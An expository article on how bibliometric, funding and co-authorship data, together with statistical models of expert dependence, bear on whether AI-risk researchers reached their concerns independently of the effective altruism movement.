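# Bibliometric and network measures of intellectual independence in AI risk research

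## The dispute and the records used to study it

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications through their authors, references, affiliations and acknowledgements. It is usually used to measure how fast a field is growing or which universities lead it. In recent years, several groups have applied it to research on the risks of artificial intelligence. Some researchers have publicly said that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. The groups' results bear on a dispute over whether these researchers reached that view separately or adopted it from one another.

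### The two claims

One side holds that concerned researchers outside effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that counts AI risk among its priorities, provide independent evidence of the risk. On this view, a professor who spent decades building neural networks, and who has no funding from the movement or friends in it, adds to the evidence by reaching the same conclusion. The other side holds that the concern comes from one connected community whose members fund, hire, train and cite each other. A long list of alarmed experts would then be closer to one opinion than to many independent ones.

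The second claim has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest appeared in October 2026 in the Stanford Review, a student publication. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Justin Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists used political action committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern.

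The milder version of the criticism does not depend on a plot. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders and researchers "live and work in the same handful of buildings", so that groupthink may pass for truth. The account is unlikely to be hostile, since the outlet's main funder is also the field's. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raises a similar worry. It compares studies of AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it attributes most of the scheming papers to "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community. Anyone can check this kind of claim against the papers' author lists.

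The dispute also concerns individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned because he feared where the work was leading, and the press reported an insider's change of heart. In the opinion piece *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) replied that Coxon had belonged to the EA network before taking either job. The two accounts differ mainly on whether Coxon's belief about the risk came before his work at the labs. If it did, that work is weaker evidence for the belief.

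The same reasoning applies to expert agreement in general. Five doctors who name the same disease give stronger evidence if each examined the patient than if four only read the first one's notes. Ordinary science provides some support for this. *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023) cites work in which centralised communities with shared authors produced less replicable findings than independent groups did. Nobody can rerun a forecast of catastrophe in a second laboratory, so the history of the forecasters gets more attention than it would elsewhere. That history cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, because a close community can spread a true belief as easily as a false one.

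### The field, the movement and the funder

AI safety has no agreed boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They concede that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Much of that work is called AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Some AI ethics researchers object that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI harms today.

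An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as a global collapse without recovery. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. The fear of machines slipping out of human control is older. *Contesting AI Safety* (Victor Zhenyi Wang, 2024) traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Half a century before effective altruism had a name, Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

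The organised field began around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join. In 2003 Bostrom gave a famous example of AI risk, an AI that pursues making paperclips to everyone's detriment, and in 2014 he published a popular book, *Superintelligence*. During the same period, academics and donors set up the first research institutes, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

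Effective altruism developed alongside them. It got its name in 2012, when members of two charities founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to find how to do the most good, then acting on the answer. Much of the movement's money goes to causes such as malaria nets. Olvera (2026), who is part of the movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

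Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and has close ties to EA. It started in 2011 as a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent of GiveWell in 2017 (Coefficient Giving, *Our History*).

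The first large grants came in 2015, when Elon Musk funded a $10 million programme at the Future of Life Institute, which invited research proposals. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* describes this as the field's first formal invitation for proposals, and reports that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it judged that there were more good proposals than the programme could fund. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received a share of the first $7 million. A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, an established professor of computer science. One stated reason was that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. The funder later claimed to have "jumpstarted the field" (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and that influence makes it harder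 to count the field's researchers as independent witnesses.

Also in 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Most academics still kept away; the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently they had regarded the field as "very fringe". Then, in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began to warn publicly of catastrophe. Those who believe that researchers came to these concerns independently usually have people like Hinton and Bengio in mind.

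### The records, and how a network comes out of them

Researchers who study this dispute with data have six kinds of record. Author lists show who worked together, reference lists show what they cited, and affiliations show where they worked. Funding acknowledgements list who paid for the work, and grant databases contain the funders' records of the same payments. Web forum posts include discussion that never reaches a journal.

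None of these records is complete. Catalogues such as OpenAlex and Scopus list authors, affiliations and references for millions of papers, but their coverage differs. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) compared works by open-access status and found nearly twice as many in OpenAlex as in Scopus, and more than three times as many in some categories. Most studies leave out forum posts because they usually lack the structured author and reference data that network software needs.

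Open Philanthropy's database listed a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date for each grant. It filed the $1,186,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute under AI but four general support grants to the same institute under global catastrophic risks, so a search limited to AI would have missed those four. Because the institute passed the $1,186,000 on to researchers, the database entry does not name the people who finally received it. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, shows selected grants for each of its funds on its website instead of keeping one central database there. This change will make later studies harder to compare with earlier ones.

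To build a network, a researcher chooses what the points are (people, papers or organisations) and which recorded links between them count as ties. An example with five invented papers is enough to show how much the network depends on these choices.

| Paper | Authors | Works cited | Funder thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames, Boyd | K, L, M | Foundation X |
| 2 | Ames, Boyd, Cole | K, L, N | Foundation X |
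| 3 | Cole, Dunn | N, R | none |
| 4 | Dunn, Egan | R, S | science agency |
| 5 | Ford | K, L, T | Foundation X |

The first network treats authors as points and ties any two who share a paper. Ames and Boyd have a tie of strength two because they wrote two papers together. Ames–Cole, Boyd–Cole, Cole–Dunn and Dunn–Egan each have strength one. Ames can reach Egan in three steps, through Cole and Dunn. Ford has no ties and looks independent.

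Bibliographic coupling maps papers by their reference lists, treating two papers as similar when they cite the same works. Ford's paper shares two works, K and L, with Paper 1, as many as Paper 2 does, so Ford moves from the edge of the map to the middle. Funding also suggests that Ford is close to the group, since Ford thanks the foundation that paid Ames, Boyd and Cole. But Ford may have cited K and L to attack them, and may have held the same opinions for years before the foundation existed.

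### The choice of papers shapes the network

A study's results depend partly on its corpus, meaning the set of papers it analyses and the rule used to select them. If the search for this small study had missed Paper 3, Ames, Boyd and Cole would form one group and Dunn and Egan another, and a reader would conclude that the two groups were unconnected.

In *AI safety*, an early quantitative survey, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 on eleven topics, from value alignment to privacy. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. They found a marked rise in research from 2015. The technical papers appeared most often in broad engineering outlets such as *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included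 "fuzzy systems" and "decision trees", so much of this corpus probably has little to do with catastrophe. They also warned that many ideas in the field appear only in blogs, and that MIRI had chosen not to publish most of its work. The survey counted papers but did not map ties between authors.

Larger studies have followed, and they define the field very differently. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, with gender bias and data poisoning among the themes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left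 6,442 on safety and ethics together. Jehn and colleagues collected all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", then removed papers that used "existential risk" in another sense, for instance about a patient's illness.

This problem was most acute for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 AI ethics papers from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection of 383 papers with 1,397 more from 35 named organisations and from individual researchers identified in earlier surveys. They acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. The bias matters little for comparing topics, but a co-authorship network built from the same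 papers would start with people who already share employers, so they would appear well connected. In ETO's 30,000 articles, the same people would be a small minority.

Routine data cleaning introduces a less obvious bias. Roytburg and Miller dropped every author with only one paper in the corpus because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse, which cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. The same rule would remove Ford from the invented network. Jehn and colleagues discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, though they later checked the discards by hand for anything important. Both steps are normal when mapping a field, but they are a problem for a study of independence because they remove people and papers with few ties before anyone measures how connected the rest are.

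### A paper's topic is not its author's opinion

The second limit is that bibliometric records describe what people write about, while the dispute concerns what they believe. Better databases would not fix this. For example, some people work on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, because they fear that a future system may deceive its makers. Others have more ordinary reasons. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, interpretability researchers quoted in Transformer, explained part of the subject's appeal to academics this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

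The labels in large studies cannot distinguish these people. Roytburg and Miller score each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matches by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A paper that matches three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. One that matches only safety terms scores 1 and counts as pure safety. They label each author by adding up the author's papers, without asking the author about catastrophe.

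Searches of conference proceedings also miss some people who fear the risks of AI. Coxon worked on training models and announced this fear in a social media post. A computer scientist may spend a whole career on image recognition and sign a public warning at the end of it without ever writing a paper on risk.

Interviews record beliefs more directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own picture of the world without deferring to other people's opinions. They disagreed about the field's standard views more than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent a field, but if experts inside it differ this much, membership is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks.

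Membership of the movement is also hard to record. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as someone considered important in EA's early days who now denies any link to it. A study that sorted researchers into EA and non-EA would need a rule for such cases. Roytburg and Miller did not need one because they sorted researchers into safety and ethics. In their data, a researcher on an EA grant and a professor with no connection to EA get the same label if both write about reward hacking.

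## What intellectual independence means and why it matters as evidence

People who call a researcher independent of effective altruism may mean that the researcher has no friends in the movement, never took its money, or worked the problem out alone. A researcher can be independent in one of these ways and not in the others. Philosophers and statisticians have identified which kind of independence makes an extra opinion count as extra evidence, but none of the bibliometric records measures it directly.

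### Five senses of independence

A person is socially independent of a group if they have no personal or working ties to its members, and financially independent if they receive no money from it. Their source is independent if they did not get the idea from the same book, teacher or article that persuaded the others. Their judgement is independent if they examined the reasons for the view themselves and would have rejected it if the reasons had been bad.

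Independence of errors is a statistical property. Suppose two students answer a yes-or-no question and the examiner knows the right answer. The students' errors are independent if learning that one student got it wrong does not change the examiner's estimate of the chance that the other did too. This may be true of students who work separately, but not of students who copy from the same neighbour.

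For any two of these five senses, a person can be independent in one but not the other, as the invented cases below show. "Yes" means the person is independent, in that sense, of the others who hold the view.

| Person | Social | Financial | Source | Errors | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger to the field who repeats a headline | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| A reader of *Superintelligence* who tests its argument | yes | yes | no | partly | yes |
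| A safety researcher's old friend who reached the view separately, from other evidence | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A professor who reached the view alone and later took a grant from people who share it | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An outsider who separately invents the same faulty forecasting method that the field uses | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Someone who simply repeats an article's opinion would look independent in most records, with no co-authors in the field, no grants and perhaps no papers, but their opinion adds no evidence beyond the article. Someone who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cites it looks less independent. Their agreement is still better evidence, because they would have objected if they had found a hole in the argument. Their errors are only partly independent of Bostrom's, since they may miss the same subtle flaw. No record would connect an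 outsider who uses the field's faulty method to anyone in the field, yet that person will be wrong exactly when the field is wrong.

Money is suspect for a different reason. It can bias a person's judgement without their noticing. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have paid for tests of the more promising drugs, so the gap may not be due to bias alone. The professor in the table acquired a financial tie after forming the belief, so the tie cannot have caused the belief, although it might make it harder to give up.

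### What a second witness adds

With Bayes' rule, we can quantify how strongly testimony supports a claim. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by its likelihood ratio, provided that it is independent of the earlier pieces both if the claim is true and if it is false.

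Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger that is real as of one that isn't. A listener starts out giving the danger a 1% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99. Warnings from ten such experts with independent errors double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, so the listener should now put the chance at about 91%. If nine of the ten copied the tenth, the odds double only once and the chance rises to about 2%, though an open letter signed by all ten would look the same in both cases.

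The philosopher Goldman asked how a layperson should treat many experts who agree. In one of his examples, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their number is irrelevant to whether the guru is right. In another, several people pass on the same rumour, and hearing it a fourth time gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it once.

When two experts X and Y agree, their joint likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio: the probability that Y agrees with X when X is right, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when X is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The second ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% when X is wrong,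 the second ratio is 2, and Y counts as a full extra witness in the example above.

Y therefore needs some ability to catch X's mistakes, and Goldman describes two ways Y could have it. Y may bypass X altogether, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. In the dispute over AI risk, a person's agreement can therefore still count as evidence even if they learned of the argument from someone in the effective altruism movement.

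The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when nobody knows how experts came to their beliefs, people should treat them as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because even when neither of two experts has influenced the other, it is "extremely common" for people in one field to have taken ideas from some third person or group. But he allowed that scientists tend to criticise one another, which gives a layperson some reason to presume partial independence. Much of the argument about concerned researchers is over this default. People who see these researchers as one community expect them to prove their independence, while those who see many separate witnesses expect critics to show otherwise.

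### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add no evidence, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather but be good judges of forecasters. If several sensible people trust this forecaster, a newcomer has more reason to believe the forecast than on the forecaster's word alone.

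The objection is a good one when followers have evidence about whom to trust. People can judge a weather forecaster by hundreds of past forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting human extinction, so a follower has to judge the forecaster by other work, such as a career in computer science. Skill at building neural networks is some evidence of skill at foreseeing what they will do, but weaker evidence than a record of correct forecasts.

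Jennifer Lackey went further in a 2013 paper, which Barnett (2019) presents and answers in *Belief Dependence*. She argues that, for people with the same evidence and equal abilities, no sense of "dependent" makes Goldman's kind of principle both true and necessary. Suppose Chad takes an exam answer from Beth. If he first considered whether Beth was reliable, or checked her working, his agreement gives an observer new information. If he copied her without thinking, he was irrational and so was never Beth's equal. Either way, Lackey says, the observer can reach the right verdict without a special rule about dependence.

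Lackey also distinguishes complete dependence on a source from partial dependence. Alves and Posselt illustrate partial dependence with two experts who each read the same newly published book and come to believe its claim. Both rely on the book, but each also brings their own expertise to it, so hearing from both gives a layperson more reason to believe the claim than hearing from only one. Many AI researchers who read *Superintelligence* were in roughly the same position as these experts.

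Barnett replies with a deliberately odd case. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that works 90% of the time. Dawn uses the chicken's head movements, which work equally well. Everyone applies their method perfectly. When the millions call a passing chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. The millions count as one opinion even though they are rational and may each have discovered the method without ever meeting the others. Lackey's argument does not cover this case because nobody in it has copied anyone.

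Barnett counts the millions as one because an observer who knew how they worked could have predicted their agreement. One opinion is completely dependent on another if knowing the other would have let the observer predict it with certainty. Two people's opinions are completely independent if one does not change the probability of the other, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. This is the independence of errors described above.

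The same test explains what followers can contribute. If Chad checks Beth's reliability before copying her, his check is the new evidence, and it would be just as informative if he fell ill and missed the exam. Coady's weather followers can be understood in the same way, as providing information about the forecaster that adds nothing once the listener knows the forecaster is good.

In Barnett's example, Beth answers five out of six questions correctly, so an observer who sees only her answer should give odds of 5 to 1 that it is right (about 83%). If Chad is equally reliable, has independent errors and gives the same answer, the odds rise to 25 to 1 (about 96%). If he copied her, they stay at 5 to 1. In another version, Chad starts from Beth's answer but checks it, with an even chance of finding and correcting a mistake. If he never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, his agreement raises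 the odds to 10 to 1 (about 91%). The critical reader of *Superintelligence* is like Chad in this last case, and their agreement is stronger evidence than a copy but weaker than a separate discovery.

How much a reader's agreement counts as evidence depends on how likely the reader would have been to accept the argument if it had been bad. Barnett raises this question about a thinker persuaded by a friend's argument, and notes that the friend's charisma lowers the value of the agreement, while a habit of contradicting the friend raises it. A reference list does not show how critically someone read a cited book.

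Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. If two people have complementary skills and rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two equally reliable people whose errors are independent. If they never make the same mistake, whatever they agree on must be true. This gives some support to the intuition that when a long-standing critic of AI safety comes to agree with the field, that agreement is unusually good evidence.

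Barnett also points out that independence applies to particular opinions rather than to people. A researcher may have worked out alone that AI systems can pursue goals nobody intended, but adopted a colleague's belief that this will happen within ten years. Calling the researcher "independent" or "not independent" would hide the difference.

### Common causes

In the chicken case, the people who agree have no contact with each other. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) studies how such agreement arises in general, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about a group that votes on a question with one right answer. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their opinions are independent once the truth is fixed, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

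They distinguish four conditions that people might have in mind when they call opinions independent:

| Condition | What it holds fixed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional independence | nothing | competent jurors, because the truth pulls them all the same way |
| State-conditional independence | the truth | jurors who are all more lenient on sunny days |
| Common-cause-conditional independence | everything that affects more than one opinion | jurors who influence one another |
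| Problem-conditional independence | the truth and all common causes | jurors who influence one another, and some cases where the jurors' separate evidence itself determines the truth |

Condorcet's theorem requires state-conditional independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions have this independence if no opinion causes another and the truth is their only common cause. They consider this a special case of limited practical importance, because people studying the same question usually share evidence, which is itself a common cause. In their example, a team of doctors reads a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative, and the doctors will all be wrong even if they never speak to each other.

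Their own version of the theorem allows for this by dividing problems into easy and hard ones. On easy problems, the available evidence supports the right answer, and each person has a probability p, above one half, of being right. On hard problems, the evidence is misleading, and each person is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. If p is 0.7 and 80% of problems are easy, one person is right 62% of the time and a very large crowd is right about 80% of the time. Adding more people cannot raise the crowd's accuracy above 80%, because the majority converges on the wrong answer to the hard problems.

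AI researchers share much of their evidence because they use the same models, read the same test results and learned from many of the same textbooks. If that evidence is misleading, it may mislead even a professor with no ties to effective altruism. Researchers who are not worried about AI risk also share training and evidence, so agreement among many of them is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

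Broomell and Budescu (2009) quantify this process in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. In their model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of several pieces of information plus some random error. If two experts give the same weights to the same pieces, the correlation between their opinions depends only on the random error. When that error has a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, the correlation is 0.8, even if the experts have no contact. The correlation can be lower if they weight the pieces differently. The model's most important parameter is the correlation between the pieces of information, because if they all support the same conclusion, it hardly matters which ones an expert relies on.

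### The effective number of opinions

Most experts are only partly independent of one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number, which can be called the effective number of opinions, is the usual way to count partly independent experts.

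Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error, the errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

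If ρ is 0, m is n and everyone counts in full. If ρ is 1, m is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between experts halves the value of consulting a hundred of them. At 0.3, increasing the number of experts from a hundred to a thousand adds less than a tenth of one independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds as "remarkably low", and the result surprised other statisticians. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) gives the geometrical intuition for why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) had already presented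 a method for merging dependent experts' forecasts.

The formula also covers the cases between the ten separate witnesses and the ten copies. If ten experts report equally strong, normally distributed signals, each of which would double the odds alone, together they multiply the odds by 2^m. That is 1,024 when the errors are independent, about 38 when ρ is 0.1, and between 6 and 7 when ρ is 0.3.

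People argue so much about a few outsiders because one independent opinion can add more than many correlated ones. A hundred experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 3.3 independent opinions. Another hundred from the same circle would add about 0.04. One equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add a whole opinion, or 25 times as much. According to Broomell and Budescu, Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that a group gains more from new members who lower the average correlation than from the best individual judges. If Hinton or Bengio were such an outsider, their warnings would deserve far more weight than two more signatures from the existing field. Whether they are depends on how their errors correlate with the field's, and a lack of earlier ties to the field would only be a clue.

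When advisers' errors are correlated, someone who assumes they are independent will be most overconfident when all the advisers agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right correlate at 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 67.

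The formula assumes that every pair of experts has the same correlation and that every expert is equally accurate, whereas real researchers fall into clusters. Two separate circles of fifty people, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each circle and none between them, are equivalent to 6.4 independent opinions, about twice as many as a single circle of a hundred. Applying the formula to concerned researchers therefore requires knowing where the clusters are as well as how strong the correlation is.

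### Why agreement and ties do not give the correlation

In Clemen and Winkler's model, ρ is the correlation between people's errors. This differs from the correlation between their opinions, which is usually higher because competent people agree whenever they are right. Suppose two experts estimate the ages of a series of buildings. The true ages have a variance of 3 (in suitable units), and each expert adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Their estimates will have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, even though their errors are uncorrelated.

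For this reason, the published figures for other professions need careful interpretation. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its number of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is not worthwhile in many cases. Putting 0.60 into the formula would reduce the 13 forecasters to 1.6 opinions, but some of that correlation comes from their getting things right, so the result would understate their independence.

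Agreement can also rise without accuracy rising. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which people who saw each other's predictions gave more similar answers and the group's accuracy could fall. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert forecasts with outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Agreement alone therefore cannot show whether concerned researchers are separately right or share a mistake.

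A long series of questions is more informative than a single one. In the simulation of 14 advisers, at least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions if their errors are independent. The share drops to 82.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and to 63% at 0.5. A panel that splits too rarely for its accuracy is probably making shared errors. This method requires knowing how accurate the panel is, which normally takes questions with known answers.

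This is the main obstacle to estimating ρ for opinions about AI risk, because whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a single question with no settled answer. A researcher could instead collect shorter-range forecasts from the same people, for example about when AI systems will pass particular tests, wait for the results and correlate the errors. That would give a measured correlation, but people who misjudge the pace of progress together might not misjudge its dangers together. The values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 in the table are illustrations, not estimates for this field.

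Counting ties does not solve this problem. Two co-authors with complementary skills may rarely make the same mistake, and two strangers may always do so if they trust the same misleading test result. A tie may also be the result of earlier agreement rather than its cause. Even if shared papers do raise the correlation of errors, an author list does not show whether five shared papers raise it by 0.01 or by 0.3, which for a hundred experts is the difference between about 50 independent opinions and about three.

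## Who writes papers with whom

Writing a paper together can take months and leaves a public record, so co-authorship is a natural place to look for a close-knit community. Two groups have mapped AI safety this way. Roytburg and Miller reported a deep divide between AI safety and AI ethics, with over 80% of collaborations falling within one field or the other. PhD students at Columbia University studied 200 AI safety papers and found nearly all the authors in a single connected network. These results give limited support to the claim that concern about AI comes from one circle, because part of each pattern also appears in randomised or ordinary scientific networks, or follows from how the researchers chose and labelled the papers. Neither group recorded who belongs to effective altruism or who fears a catastrophe.

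### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller started with papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four in machine learning, five in language processing and three devoted to ethics, fairness or security. They left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed. They then used 216 keywords to narrow the 102,329 papers to 11,831. When tested on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%.

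They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each remaining paper by whether its title and abstract showed safety or ethics to be its main subject. In a sample of 120 papers, its labels matched one human annotator's on 109 and the other's on 113. This filtering left 6,442 papers, and the author network included the 4,564 authors with at least two of them.

The study used a language model to filter the papers and keywords to label them. The safety keywords include "existential risk" but also "testing", "explainability" and "prompt injection". The ethics keywords include "copyright" and "hate speech". Someone who only makes image classifiers more robust can therefore count as purely a safety author. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 (27%) were purely safety, 1,003 (22%) purely ethics and 2,328 (51%) mixed.

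### The measures and the null models

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Among the five invented authors used earlier, Ames, Boyd and Cole have all written with each other, Cole has also written with Dunn, and Dunn has written with Egan. If Ames, Boyd and Cole work on safety and Dunn and Egan work on ethics, four of the five ties are within a group, so homophily is 80%.

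The shortest path between two authors is the chain with the fewest ties. Ames is three steps, or "hops", from Egan. Roytburg and Miller also calculated a weighted distance, in which each tie's length is one divided by the number of joint papers, so two people with four joint papers are a quarter of a unit apart. Their third measure, bridge concentration, is the share of shortest paths between the two groups that pass through the best-connected authors. In the example, four of the six safety–ethics paths pass through Cole, who has the most ties.

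These numbers mean little without a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what values to expect by chance. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (Laber and Klein, 2026) defines homophily as more ties between similar people than chance would produce, so on this definition a raw percentage can't show homophily until it is compared with the value expected by chance.

The label-shuffle null keeps every tie in place and reassigns the labels at random. There are ten ways to assign three safety labels and two ethics labels to the five invented authors. Across these ten arrangements, an average of two of the five ties (40%) join authors with the same label. Only the original arrangement reaches 80%, so the p-value, the share of arrangements with a result at least that high, is 0.1. With thousands of authors, there are too many arrangements to list, so Roytburg and Miller ran 1,000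 random shuffles.

This kind of control can change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used it to study race and gender in computer science co-authorship. It reports strong racial homophily in the three largest groups but does not reproduce the gender homophily that some earlier studies found among men. One explanation it offers is that correct measurement requires controlling for network structure.

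The rewiring null keeps each author's number of ties but changes who is tied to whom. For example, it might replace Ames–Boyd and Dunn–Egan with Ames–Dunn and Boyd–Egan. Its weakness is that it ignores how the ties came about. Chodrow (2019), in *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs*, points out that a paper by six people becomes 15 pairwise ties, and that shuffling those ties compares the real literature with an imaginary one in which every paper has two authors. Chodrow shows that the choice of null can reverse a result, because some networks are more clustered than the two-author null predicts but less clustered than predicted by one that preserves the number of authors on each paper.

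### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is a homophily of 83.1% in the author network. For safety researchers alone they report 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. The overall figure can exceed both because a tie between the groups lowers each group's own share but appears only once in the total. Suppose there are 1,000 ties between safety authors, 773 between ethics authors and 361 across the two groups:

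- Safety: 1,000 / (1,000 + 361) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 773 / (773 + 361) = 68.2%
- Overall: (1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%

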